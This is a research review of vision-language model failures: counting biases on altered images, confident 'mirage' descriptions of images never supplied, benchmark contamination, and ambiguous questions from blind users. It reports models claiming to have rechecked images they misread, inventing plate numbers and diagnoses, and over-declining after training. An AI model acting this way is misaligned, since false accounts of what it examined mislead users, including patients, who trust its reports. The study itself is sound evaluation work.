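It is less clear that the encoder had counted the legs. The classifier learned to separate two groups from thousands of examples, and it could have used any difference between them. If the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, as in the main test, traces of that editing might have helped it tell them apart. A control experiment makes this less worrying. On drawings of four or five rectangles, where neither number is more familiar, the classifier reached 99.42% accuracy. But the complete model got only 65.52% of these drawings right, so it used the available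 information badly even when it had no strong prior. The language part of this model has only half a billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger models.

### Checking again, thinking longer and using tools

If the information is available inside the model, a second look might help the model use it. Vo and colleagues followed each answer with a message asking the model to double-check and give a final answer. Mean accuracy rose by 2.70 points to 19.75%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.27 points and o4-mini only 0.36. Telling the models in advance to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible added 1.87 points.

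In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it had looked again at a three-legged rooster and could clearly see two legs. It also said it had recounted the stripes on a 12-stripe American flag and found 13, seven red and six white. Telling models to find each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals by only 0.67 points. For a lion with five legs, all five models listed four and described the position of each. A user would probably take such a list as evidence that the model had examined the image.

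The models were also consistent and confident. When o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question five times, an average of 92.79% of the answers to a question matched the most frequent one. The models reported 91.25% confidence but were right only 17.89% of the time.

Showing the models a labelled example of a five-legged animal raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals from 9.52% to 25.27%, but o4-mini's only from 0.18% to 1.84%. In one reply, o4-mini dismissed the label as a mistake. With a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% and o4-mini 8.30%. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) applies this approach to other kinds of question too, and its results show that the problem isn't limited to counting. Accuracy was 47.4 points lower on counterfactual images than on real ones for questions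 about direction, and 42.0 points lower for questions about spatial relations.

For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning traces got longer, then declined. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, but the models determined the length of their own reasoning, so a confusing picture could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer.

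The same problem affects the results for image tools. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures by running code. Its accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without tools on the same pictures. It used the tools for only 29.66% of the questions and scored 51.59% on those, but it may have used them mostly on questions where tools help. On the animal pictures, where it used the tools fairly often, it was right only 8.33% of the time when it did so.

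### Are the pictures unfair?

Animals with an extra leg are rare, and an image generator may leave odd shapes behind. But poor editing can't explain the results for flags and boards, which the researchers drew with code. Some small models also handled the animals well. Moondream-2B, which has a counting function that marks each object with a point for a program to count, got 74.36% of the altered animals right. Molmo-72B, another model trained to point, got 90.11% right on the questions where it pointed.

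Vo and colleagues also asked 78 people to count the legs of ten animals each, half of them altered, and showed each animal for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. They summarise the human scores as about 45 to 96%, but their detailed table gives 50.00% on altered animals after 0.2 seconds and 93.75% after 2 seconds. With only 0.2 seconds, people also gave the familiar number 34.44% of the time. The participants had a slight advantage because they chose from a list of options while the models had to supply a number, but this matters little given the models' score of 2.12%.

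The human test covered only animals, so it didn't measure how well people count the lines on a Go board with 18 or 20 lines instead of 19. A model that can't count that many lines might sensibly guess 19. A high bias rate on the boards is therefore weaker evidence than a high bias rate on the animals.

### CounterCount and the models of 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, make this criticism of VLMBias and try to avoid the problem by keeping most numbers small. They generated 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. Each pair has an ordinary picture and one where a part appears an unusual number of times, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models chose from four options, which always included the familiar number and the correct one.

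The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the familiar number in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong number in 11.4%. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but these scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture. The participants had also passed an entry test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures.

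Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were recent commercial ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. A ranking based on ordinary pictures would have put Sonnet 5 ahead of Gemma-4-31B, even though Sonnet 5 was more biased.

The rise from 17.05% on VLMBias to 49.5% on CounterCount doesn't measure progress, because the pictures differ and many of CounterCount's changes are larger. The four answer options explain little of the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. GPT-5's results on VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues added later, are better evidence of progress. The model scored 30.72% overall and 84.72% on the chess and xiangqi pieces, but only 4.76% on the animals.

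The two studies found different effects of model size. On VLMBias, the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, had higher bias rates than the smaller ones. On CounterCount, larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, with Gemma 3 as the exception.

They also differ on how much the subject's name matters. Vo and colleagues found that naming the subject in the question lowered accuracy by 4.75 points in two models. About half of this loss came from the chess and xiangqi pieces, and accuracy on the animals did not change. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" and saw almost no effect. For animals at least, the picture alone seems enough to make the model give the familiar number.

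Their attempts to weaken that trigger had small effects. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, much less than removing the background did in VLMBias, perhaps because a sharp leg or feather still reveals the animal. Letting four open models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In two models, the parts to be counted received more attention when the answer was correct, by 35.2% in one and 19.6% in the other. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Even this figure is optimistic, because the researchers gave the program the region to focus on and picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

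Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main comparison, so GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 might do somewhat better in normal use. Newer flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have no published scores on either benchmark, but in late 2026, tests with other easy visual questions still found models answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked.

### When the familiar answer is the sensible one

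A prior is useful because it is usually right. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that the visual evidence in a particular picture favours five over four by 100 to 1. Four is still about 100 times as likely as five, because a shadow or a tail that looks like a leg is far more common than a fifth leg. A model that answers "four" would then be using weak evidence well, and training it to count every apparent extra leg would make it worse on ordinary photographs.

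If this were the whole explanation, a warning about altered pictures should help a great deal, because it gives the models good reason to expect them. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. So the models either failed to adjust their expectations or got too little usable evidence from the picture, and neither problem would justify the wrong answer.

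The familiar answer is least useful to someone who asks because something may be wrong, such as a mechanic checking whether a wheel still has all its bolts. CounterCount has no such photographs, but it compares missing parts with added ones. The models gave the familiar number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts missing and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. A missing leg can look like one hidden behind another, which makes the familiar answer more understandable, although the researchers checked that the edited areas were fully visible.

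## Answers about images that were never supplied

Sometimes a model receives a question about an image without the image itself. The upload may have failed, or a program may have dropped the attachment before passing the question on. If a user asks the model to read the label on a packet of biscuits, it should reply that it has no photograph. If it makes up the text instead, the user has little reason to doubt the answer, because they believe they sent the picture.

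*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a confident description of an image that was never supplied. The paper distinguishes mirages from hallucinations that add a false detail to the description of a real image. A model can produce a mirage and still answer a question correctly, because some answers are easy to guess.

### How often models describe a missing image

To measure this, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, paintings and satellite views. They sent each question without an image or further instructions, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

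GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate, the percentage of replies that did neither, averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a tissue sample, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each gave microscopic details that fit its answer.

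The judge did not check whether a reply described anything. A reply of only "rib fracture" counted as a mirage, while a detailed invented description that expressed doubt did not. The mirage rate therefore measures how often replies lack a warning, which matters most to the user, but not how much the model invents.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Evaluators often tell vision-language models to base their statements on the visual evidence. With such an instruction, most models had mirage rates of 90 to 100%. The instruction is supposed to tie answers to the image, but it also implies that there is one. The line "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rates too, even in the consumer apps, where models otherwise detected missing images more often than through the programming interface. This line gives the model false information, so the model is not the only cause of the result.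 But software that adds such a line automatically could create the same situation after a failed upload.

### OpenAI's tests with missing charts

OpenAI ran a similar test for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the launch announcement, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

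Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, divides the prompts by how strictly they specify the answer's format. One strict instruction, "Only output an integer", leaves no room to say that the chart is missing.

| Model | Strict requirements (%) | Lenient requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8 | 54.0 |

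OpenAI attributes the increase partly to the strict prompts, where GPT-5.2 prioritized following the required format over abstaining. This fits the difference between 88.8% and 54.0%, but the rate under lenient requirements also rose by 20 points. GPT-5.1's results also show that a strict format doesn't force a model to answer. The increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the launch announcement gives a single figure and doesn't mention output requirements.

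OpenAI estimates that deception in ordinary ChatGPT conversations fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 over the same period. So a model can improve in everyday use and still get much worse at noticing a missing image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes checks for deception on conversations representative of ordinary use. Missing images are presumably rare in these conversations, so a model could do well on average and still handle them badly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Anthropic test for "input hallucinations", which include inventing content from missing inputs.

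GPT-5's 9% and the average of over 60% in *Mirage* are compatible because the tests differ. OpenAI asked only about charts, while Phantom-0 covers 20 subjects. The 9% applies to GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, whereas Asadi and colleagues also included versions with little or no reasoning. OpenAI counted attempts to answer, even if they contained only a number, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply without a warning. In both tests, changing the prompt could move the rate by tens of percentage points, so neither figure is a fixed property of a model.

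### Black images and wrong images

Models can also be given an image that has nothing to do with the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired each question in its benchmark with the right image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black image. With an ordinary prompt, the 14 models tested had mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0%. This rate is the share of all inputs that were wrongly accepted, and since a quarter of the inputs had the right image, it cannot exceed 75%. As a share of the unsuitable images alone, the range is 76 to 100%. The mirage rates are therefore not directly comparable with the similar figures from Phantom-0. The 14 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than any model in the Stanford study.

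### Invented scans that lean towards disease

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues examined the content of Gemini 3 Pro's mirages. They asked the model to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices during text generation. Each prompt contained the line about one attachment, but they never supplied an image.

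"Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

This preference is partly understandable. The prompt asked for a diagnosis, which encourages the model to name a disease, and doctors usually order a pathology image because they already suspect something. A model that guesses which image typically accompanies such a question will often guess one from a sick patient. The answer is still dangerous for someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload. The opposite error is dangerous too. In the main test, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, which could reassure a patient who needs treatment. Models also make mistakes about medical images they do receive.

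### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. From the two accuracies they calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

One of the benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM, has 2,000 medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them (877) correctly without images and 65.5% with images. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is 67%. Across all six benchmarks, the models' mirage scores averaged 70 to 80%.

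A model can earn part of this score by guessing. Picking one of five options at random gets 20% right, which would give a mirage score of 31% to a model that reaches 65.5% with images. GPT-5.1 scored 23.9 points above chance without images and 45.5 points above chance with them, so it kept about half of its advantage. Chance matters even more in VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 75% right there with images would get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random without them.

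The name is also a little misleading, since a model can pick the right option without describing an image. For VQA-RAD, the prompt limited answers to three words. A high mirage score means that a model can often answer correctly from the text alone, whether or not it has invented an image.

Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added, but some of their own numbers contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These numbers come from a later part of the paper and may belong to separate runs. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the claim holds on all three benchmarks for which the paper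 gives the counts.

The scores may be high partly because models saw the public benchmarks, or text about them, during training. When the researchers added the benchmark's name to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about images using only text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

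On a private, held-out part of ReXVQA, this model outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

The comparison was uneven because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, which taught it how the benchmark's right and wrong options tend to differ. The radiologists had no comparable practice. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray, especially if the model has trained on similar questions. It doesn't show that radiologists read X-rays badly, or that the frontier models ignored the images. A good next step would be to train a model on the same 100,000 questions with their images and compare its score with the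 text-only model's, which would show how much the images contribute.

### Guessing compared with assuming an image

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't require the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reasons.

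Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the announcement in 23 subjects and worse in 5, with 2 ties. The paper concludes that the model works in two modes. It can use hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image exists, but it reasons more cautiously from what the question openly states when it treats its answer as a guess.

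The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two prompts differed in more than the model's belief about the image. One asked for a guess, and a model may put less effort into a guess. The instruction to guess also followed a standard prompt that told the model to answer from the image, so the model received contradictory instructions. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark builder who only asks models to guess will miss some of the questions that the models can answer without an image.

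### Removing questions that models can answer without images

B-Clean, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose for fairer comparisons, has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and without telling it that they are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and then also remove any remaining question that it answers correctly.
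4. Test all the models with images on what is left.

They applied it to three models and skipped the optional step. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. The table shows accuracy with images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
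| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean also discards questions that models answer correctly by luck, so the results don't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered without an image. If three models picked answers at random, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options, and B-Clean would remove all of these.

The MicroVQA counts suggest that luck played a large part. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.1%. If these successes had been independent, at least one model would have been right on 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. If a large group of questions had obvious answers, the models' correct answers would have overlapped much more. There was more overlap on the other two benchmarks, where 74% and 75% of the questions were removed,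 compared with the 82% and 85% expected under independence.

The accuracies after cleaning are also too low to measure visual ability. GPT-5.1 got 37 of the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions right, while random choice among five options would get about 48. This may be because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong when guessing from the text, so a model that can't interpret the image and repeats that guess will be wrong every time.

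Asadi and colleagues emphasise that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. After cleaning, the two models were about 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to tell which is better.

The result also depends on which models take part. Adding a fourth model would remove more questions and change every model's score, and the researchers warn against comparing the results with those of models outside the group. A model that correctly refuses to answer without an image could also score higher, because it removes no questions in the second step. Questions it could have guessed from the text stay in the test unless another model answers them.

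A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use an image when given one. A doctor who reads that a heavy smoker has lost weight and is coughing blood may suspect lung cancer before seeing the X-ray, but will still examine it. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. To test whether a model used the image for a particular answer, researchers have to change the image so that the right answer changes too, as Vo and colleagues did with the five-legged animals.

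### One failure or two?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models while an image was present. They argue that the same behaviour has two causes. One is textual bias, where the model answers from the question alone. The other is what they call a spurious image, where the model builds an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that.

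They began by comparing each model's replies with and without the image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the reply with the image as normal. They left out unclear cases. The labels are approximate, since a model might use the image and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

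Next, they reworded the questions slightly to get pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. On VQA-RAD, classifiers of one common type recognised mirage-like replies 75% of the time in Ovis2.5-2B and 72% of the time in the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 62% and 59%, so the internal states contained some information that the wording didn't. The training sets were small, with 98 replies for Ovis and 222 for Qwen.

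Another type of classifier used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, and reached 96 to 97% on the same benchmark. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

The argument for two causes relies on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the text of a question helps a model find the correct answer, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

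$$\text{PHI} = \log \frac{P_{\text{question}}}{P_{\text{empty}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{question}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reading the question without the image, and $P_{\text{empty}}$ is the probability it assigns to the same answer when the prompt is only "What is the answer?" A positive value means the text helps. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini also classified 98% of the mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD as answers to questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Because the question text helps so little on VQA-RAD, Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model relies on an imagined picture there.

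But the index measures only how much the text helps a model reach the correct answer. If the words "Is there a fracture?" make a model favour yes and the correct answer is no, the index is negative, even though the model used only the text. The low value on VQA-RAD could therefore reflect misleading textual biases instead of imagined pictures. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction between these two causes as a hypothesis and say that testing it requires experiments that alter a model's internal states. If they are right, removing textual clues from benchmarks and training data would not address the imagined pictures.

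### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer to a question about an image. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, is

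$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^* = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given the question $Q$, with or without the image $V$. The difference $I$ is the information that the image adds. If yes and no are equally common and the image always settles the matter, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If the answer is yes nine times out of ten, it costs only 0.47 bits, so there is less pressure to look.

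Some pressure to use the image remains, so a well-trained model should still learn to use it. The other half of their argument explains mirages better. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so a model never learns what to do in that case. It may answer as if it had the image that usually goes with such a question.

A remedy called TIDE adds questions without the right image to the training data. An early stage trains the projector to match questions with the right images. The main stage then pairs each question separately with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For the last three, the correct response is to decline.

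Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten open models, some of them several times with different random seeds. The mirage rate on black and wrong images fell from between 45.0 and 88.2% to between 2.9 and 18.1%. Mirages about black images disappeared, and most of the rest concerned wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The judge in this study received a caption of the image the model had seen, so it could tell an honest description of the wrong image from a mirage. Teaching models to refuse in general did not have the same effect, which supports the idea that they need practice with missing and wrong images in particular.

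Miah and colleagues leave the model unchanged and check the image before the model answers. Their detector uses CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare the question with small patches of the image. The detector let through 10% of the unsuitable images, but correctly sorted only 83.5% of all inputs into related, unrelated and blank.

Both methods can also reject suitable images. In four training runs with TIDE, the same model rejected between 3.5 and 25.0% of valid images, depending on the run. A blind user who gets such a refusal may keep retaking the photograph without knowing that the first one was fine.

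## Photographs taken by blind people: questions with several answers or none

The photograph a model receives may not settle the question. It may be blurred, the label may face away from the camera, or the question may fit several things in the picture. Most benchmarks contain few such cases because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures. Blind people who photograph something to find out what it is can't check for these problems before they ask.

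### From a phone app to a dataset

In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from questions that blind people had asked through VizWiz, originally a phone app released in May 2011. Users could take a picture, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from online workers or through social media. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions, and users agreed to share 48,169 of these anonymously.

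Online workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognise a voice. Workers and experts then removed pictures that might identify someone, along with 7,477 entries that had no usable question. The published dataset has 31,173 questions. Because prescriptions and financial statements counted as personal information, this filtering probably removed many of the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

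The questions are short, with a median of five words, and the most common one is "What is this?" Some recordings began too late, which left fragments such as "oven set to thanks?" Ten workers answered each question. They could also reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, as with "What type of pills are these?", or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer, as with "When is the expiration date?" For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these two replies.

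Systems trained on an older dataset scored about 14% on VizWiz, where people scored 75%. Training on VizWiz raised the systems' score to about 47%, but much of the gain came from learning when to answer "unanswerable". One retrained system scored 80% on questions whose correct answer was "unanswerable" and 27% on the large group of questions that needed an answer other than yes, no or a number. About three fifths of its total score came from the unanswerable questions, so the total is a poor measure of how well it could read a label.

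### Why people gave different answers

All ten workers gave exactly the same answer to only about 4% of the VizWiz questions. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked other workers to choose from nine reasons why the answers differed. They did this for the remaining VizWiz questions and for 15,034 questions from VQA 2.0, which were written by sighted people. Five workers judged each question, and a reason counted if at least two of them chose it.

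Ambiguity was the most common reason for disagreement between answers, affecting 81.3% of the questions. Answers that differed in detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", affected 72.9%, and synonyms 68.3%. Careless answers affected only about 1%. The two datasets were similar except in a few respects, mainly picture quality. Poor images contributed to the disagreement in 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of those in the other dataset.

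The figure for ambiguity is probably too high. Workers usually chose this label together with the ones for synonyms or differences in detail, so some who saw the answers "mug" and "cup" may have ticked ambiguity as well. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) also points out that many examples labeled ambiguous have a clear question and an unclear picture. It calls a question ambiguous only if the annotators were in effect answering different questions.

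Three causes are worth separating, because the user needs a different reply in each case:

- The question doesn't say which object it means. When VizWiz users asked "What is this?" about a picture with several objects, the answers could include "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". A model could list the objects or ask which one the user means.
- The photograph has lost the answer. If the expiry date is blurred or outside the frame, the model should say so and explain how to retake the picture.
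- The scene itself allows two readings. A sharp photograph of a low sun over the sea could show sunrise or sunset. Neither a better camera nor a clearer question would help, so the model should give both possibilities.

### Several regions that each support an answer

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond the One*, call a question visually ambiguous if at least two distinct regions of the image each support a valid answer on their own. In the kitchen table example, "What is next to the keyboard?" is ambiguous because the mug supports one answer and the biscuits another. Researchers who use this definition don't have to collect every acceptable answer. But it doesn't cover the low sun example, where one region supports both readings.

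Chen and colleagues found that current models consistently under-reported ambiguity when answering normally. They typically settled on one region even when several supported valid answers. But the researchers detected signs of the ambiguity in the models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes on the way to an answer. To do this they used a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Vo and colleagues used for the five-legged animals.

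The researchers then used these signals to choose how a model answers. If the hidden states indicate ambiguity, the model answers for several regions, and otherwise it gives a single answer. The method recovered additional valid answers without causing excessive hallucination. Being selective matters because a model that always has to find a second answer may invent one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recognise ambiguity internally but often fail to express it. The probe alone doesn't establish this. Questions about crowded pictures are often ambiguous, so the probe might succeed by detecting crowding, even if the model never related the objects to the question. The recovered answers are better evidence, because they show that the models could answer for the other regions.

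How well a model detects ambiguity also depends on the source of the ambiguity. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), models were good at spotting unclear wording, such as a pronoun with no clear referent. They were much worse when several objects in the picture fitted the words, and two models caught only 32.8% and 39.7% of such cases. A model can spot a vague pronoun from the text alone, but it has to compare the text with the picture to find a second matching object. Reasoning before answering may help. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) tested four models on labelling questions as ambiguous or unambiguous, and step-by-step prompts considerably improved the results of three.

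### Asking the user what they mean

A model that detects an ambiguity could ask the user about it. To test whether asking leads to better answers, researchers need to know what the user meant. For *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4 make clear questions vague. For example, "What is the item the man is resting on used for?" became "What is the item used for?" Other questions left unclear what kind of answer the user wanted or contained a misspelling, such as "invent" for "event".

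GPT-4 also simulated the user, who could reply only yes or no. The model could ask up to three questions before it had to answer. Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on these dialogues, then on pairs of replies that taught it to prefer asking when the user's question was vague and answering when it was clear.

The larger of their two models scored 37.9% when it could ask for clarification and 31.6% when it had to answer directly. It scored 33.3% when given an image caption instead of the dialogue, so most of the gain came from the dialogue. The model asked about 54% of the vague questions, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. When it asked, the question was vague 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The final score is still low, which suggests that the model often failed to answer even after finding out what the user meant.

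Asking isn't always the best reply. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, divide questions into four levels:

| Level | Situation | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question names its object clearly | Answer |
| 1 | "This" can only mean one prominent object | Infer the object and answer |
| 2 | Two or three objects fit | Answer for each |
| 3 | Many objects fit | Ask which one |

Researchers sorted MSCOCO photographs by the number of prominent objects, judged from each object's size and position, and used GPT-5 to write the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often picked one object and answered confidently when they should have listed several or asked for clarification. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the expected reply to 97.11% of questions at level 0 but only 0.78% at level 3.

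The same model scored 0.11% at level 1, but this looks worse than it is because levels 0 and 1 both call for a direct answer. The reference answers for level 1 mainly add an explanation of what "this" refers to. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also partly subjective. When three people chose the best strategy for 50 questions at each of these levels, their majority choice matched the official strategy for only 32 of the 50 questions at each level.

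Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, tried to produce these replies without retraining. They tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters, using questions from Jian and colleagues for asking and from Jang and Kim for listing. By default, the models almost never asked. The researchers changed this by adding a vector to the model's hidden state $h$ while it wrote its reply:

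$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the average difference between the hidden states for replies that acknowledge an ambiguity and those for replies that ignore it. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards asking a clarifying question or listing several answers, and a negative one towards giving a single answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a positive $\alpha$ alone raised the share of ambiguous questions it met with a clarifying question to only 3%. An instruction to ask when in doubt raised it to 44%, and the two together raised it to 92%.

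But the combination also made the models ask for clarification or list several answers when the question was clear. Averaged over the models, they handled 59.0% of the questions appropriately, not much better than the 50% a model would get by always answering directly. Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to detect ambiguity and used its output to choose the sign of $\alpha$. This raised the figure to 77.0%. The classifier was right 93.8% of the time on the questions from Jang and Kim and 77.2% on those from Jian and colleagues. It always used the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, even when one of the other two models was being steered, so the result doesn't show that those models had detected the ambiguity themselves. The measure also doesn't account for whether the listed answers are true.

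Clarifying questions may help blind users less than these tests suggest. In *AQUA*, one sample reply asks which piece of furniture the user means, since the room has a lot of it. Someone who can't see the room may not know the options. A question that names them, such as "Do you mean the mug or the packet of biscuits?", would be more useful because it also tells the user what the photograph shows.

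### Questions that a model should reject or leave open

A question has no answer if it rests on a mistake or the picture lacks the necessary information. HaloQuest covers both cases with its false-premise and insufficient-context questions. Wang and colleagues asked people to write questions related to a picture that nobody could answer by looking at it, and later sorted them into these two types. A third type of question concerns details that are visible but hard to make out.

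In 2024, human graders accepted 76.1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers and 68.1% of GPT-4o's. The best open model, BEiT-3, reached 35.9%, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA reached 10.9%. The comparison is not exact because the commercial models answered only questions about pictures without people. BEiT-3 was also one of the smallest open models, which suggests that size alone did not solve the problem.

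Training on HaloQuest reduced hallucination without lowering performance on standard visual question answering. About 58% of the training questions have a false premise or lack the necessary context, so a model might learn to object or decline too often. The stable results on standard tests make this less likely, but those tests mostly use clear photographs. An overly cautious model would be more likely to decline wrongly when a label is slightly blurred but readable.

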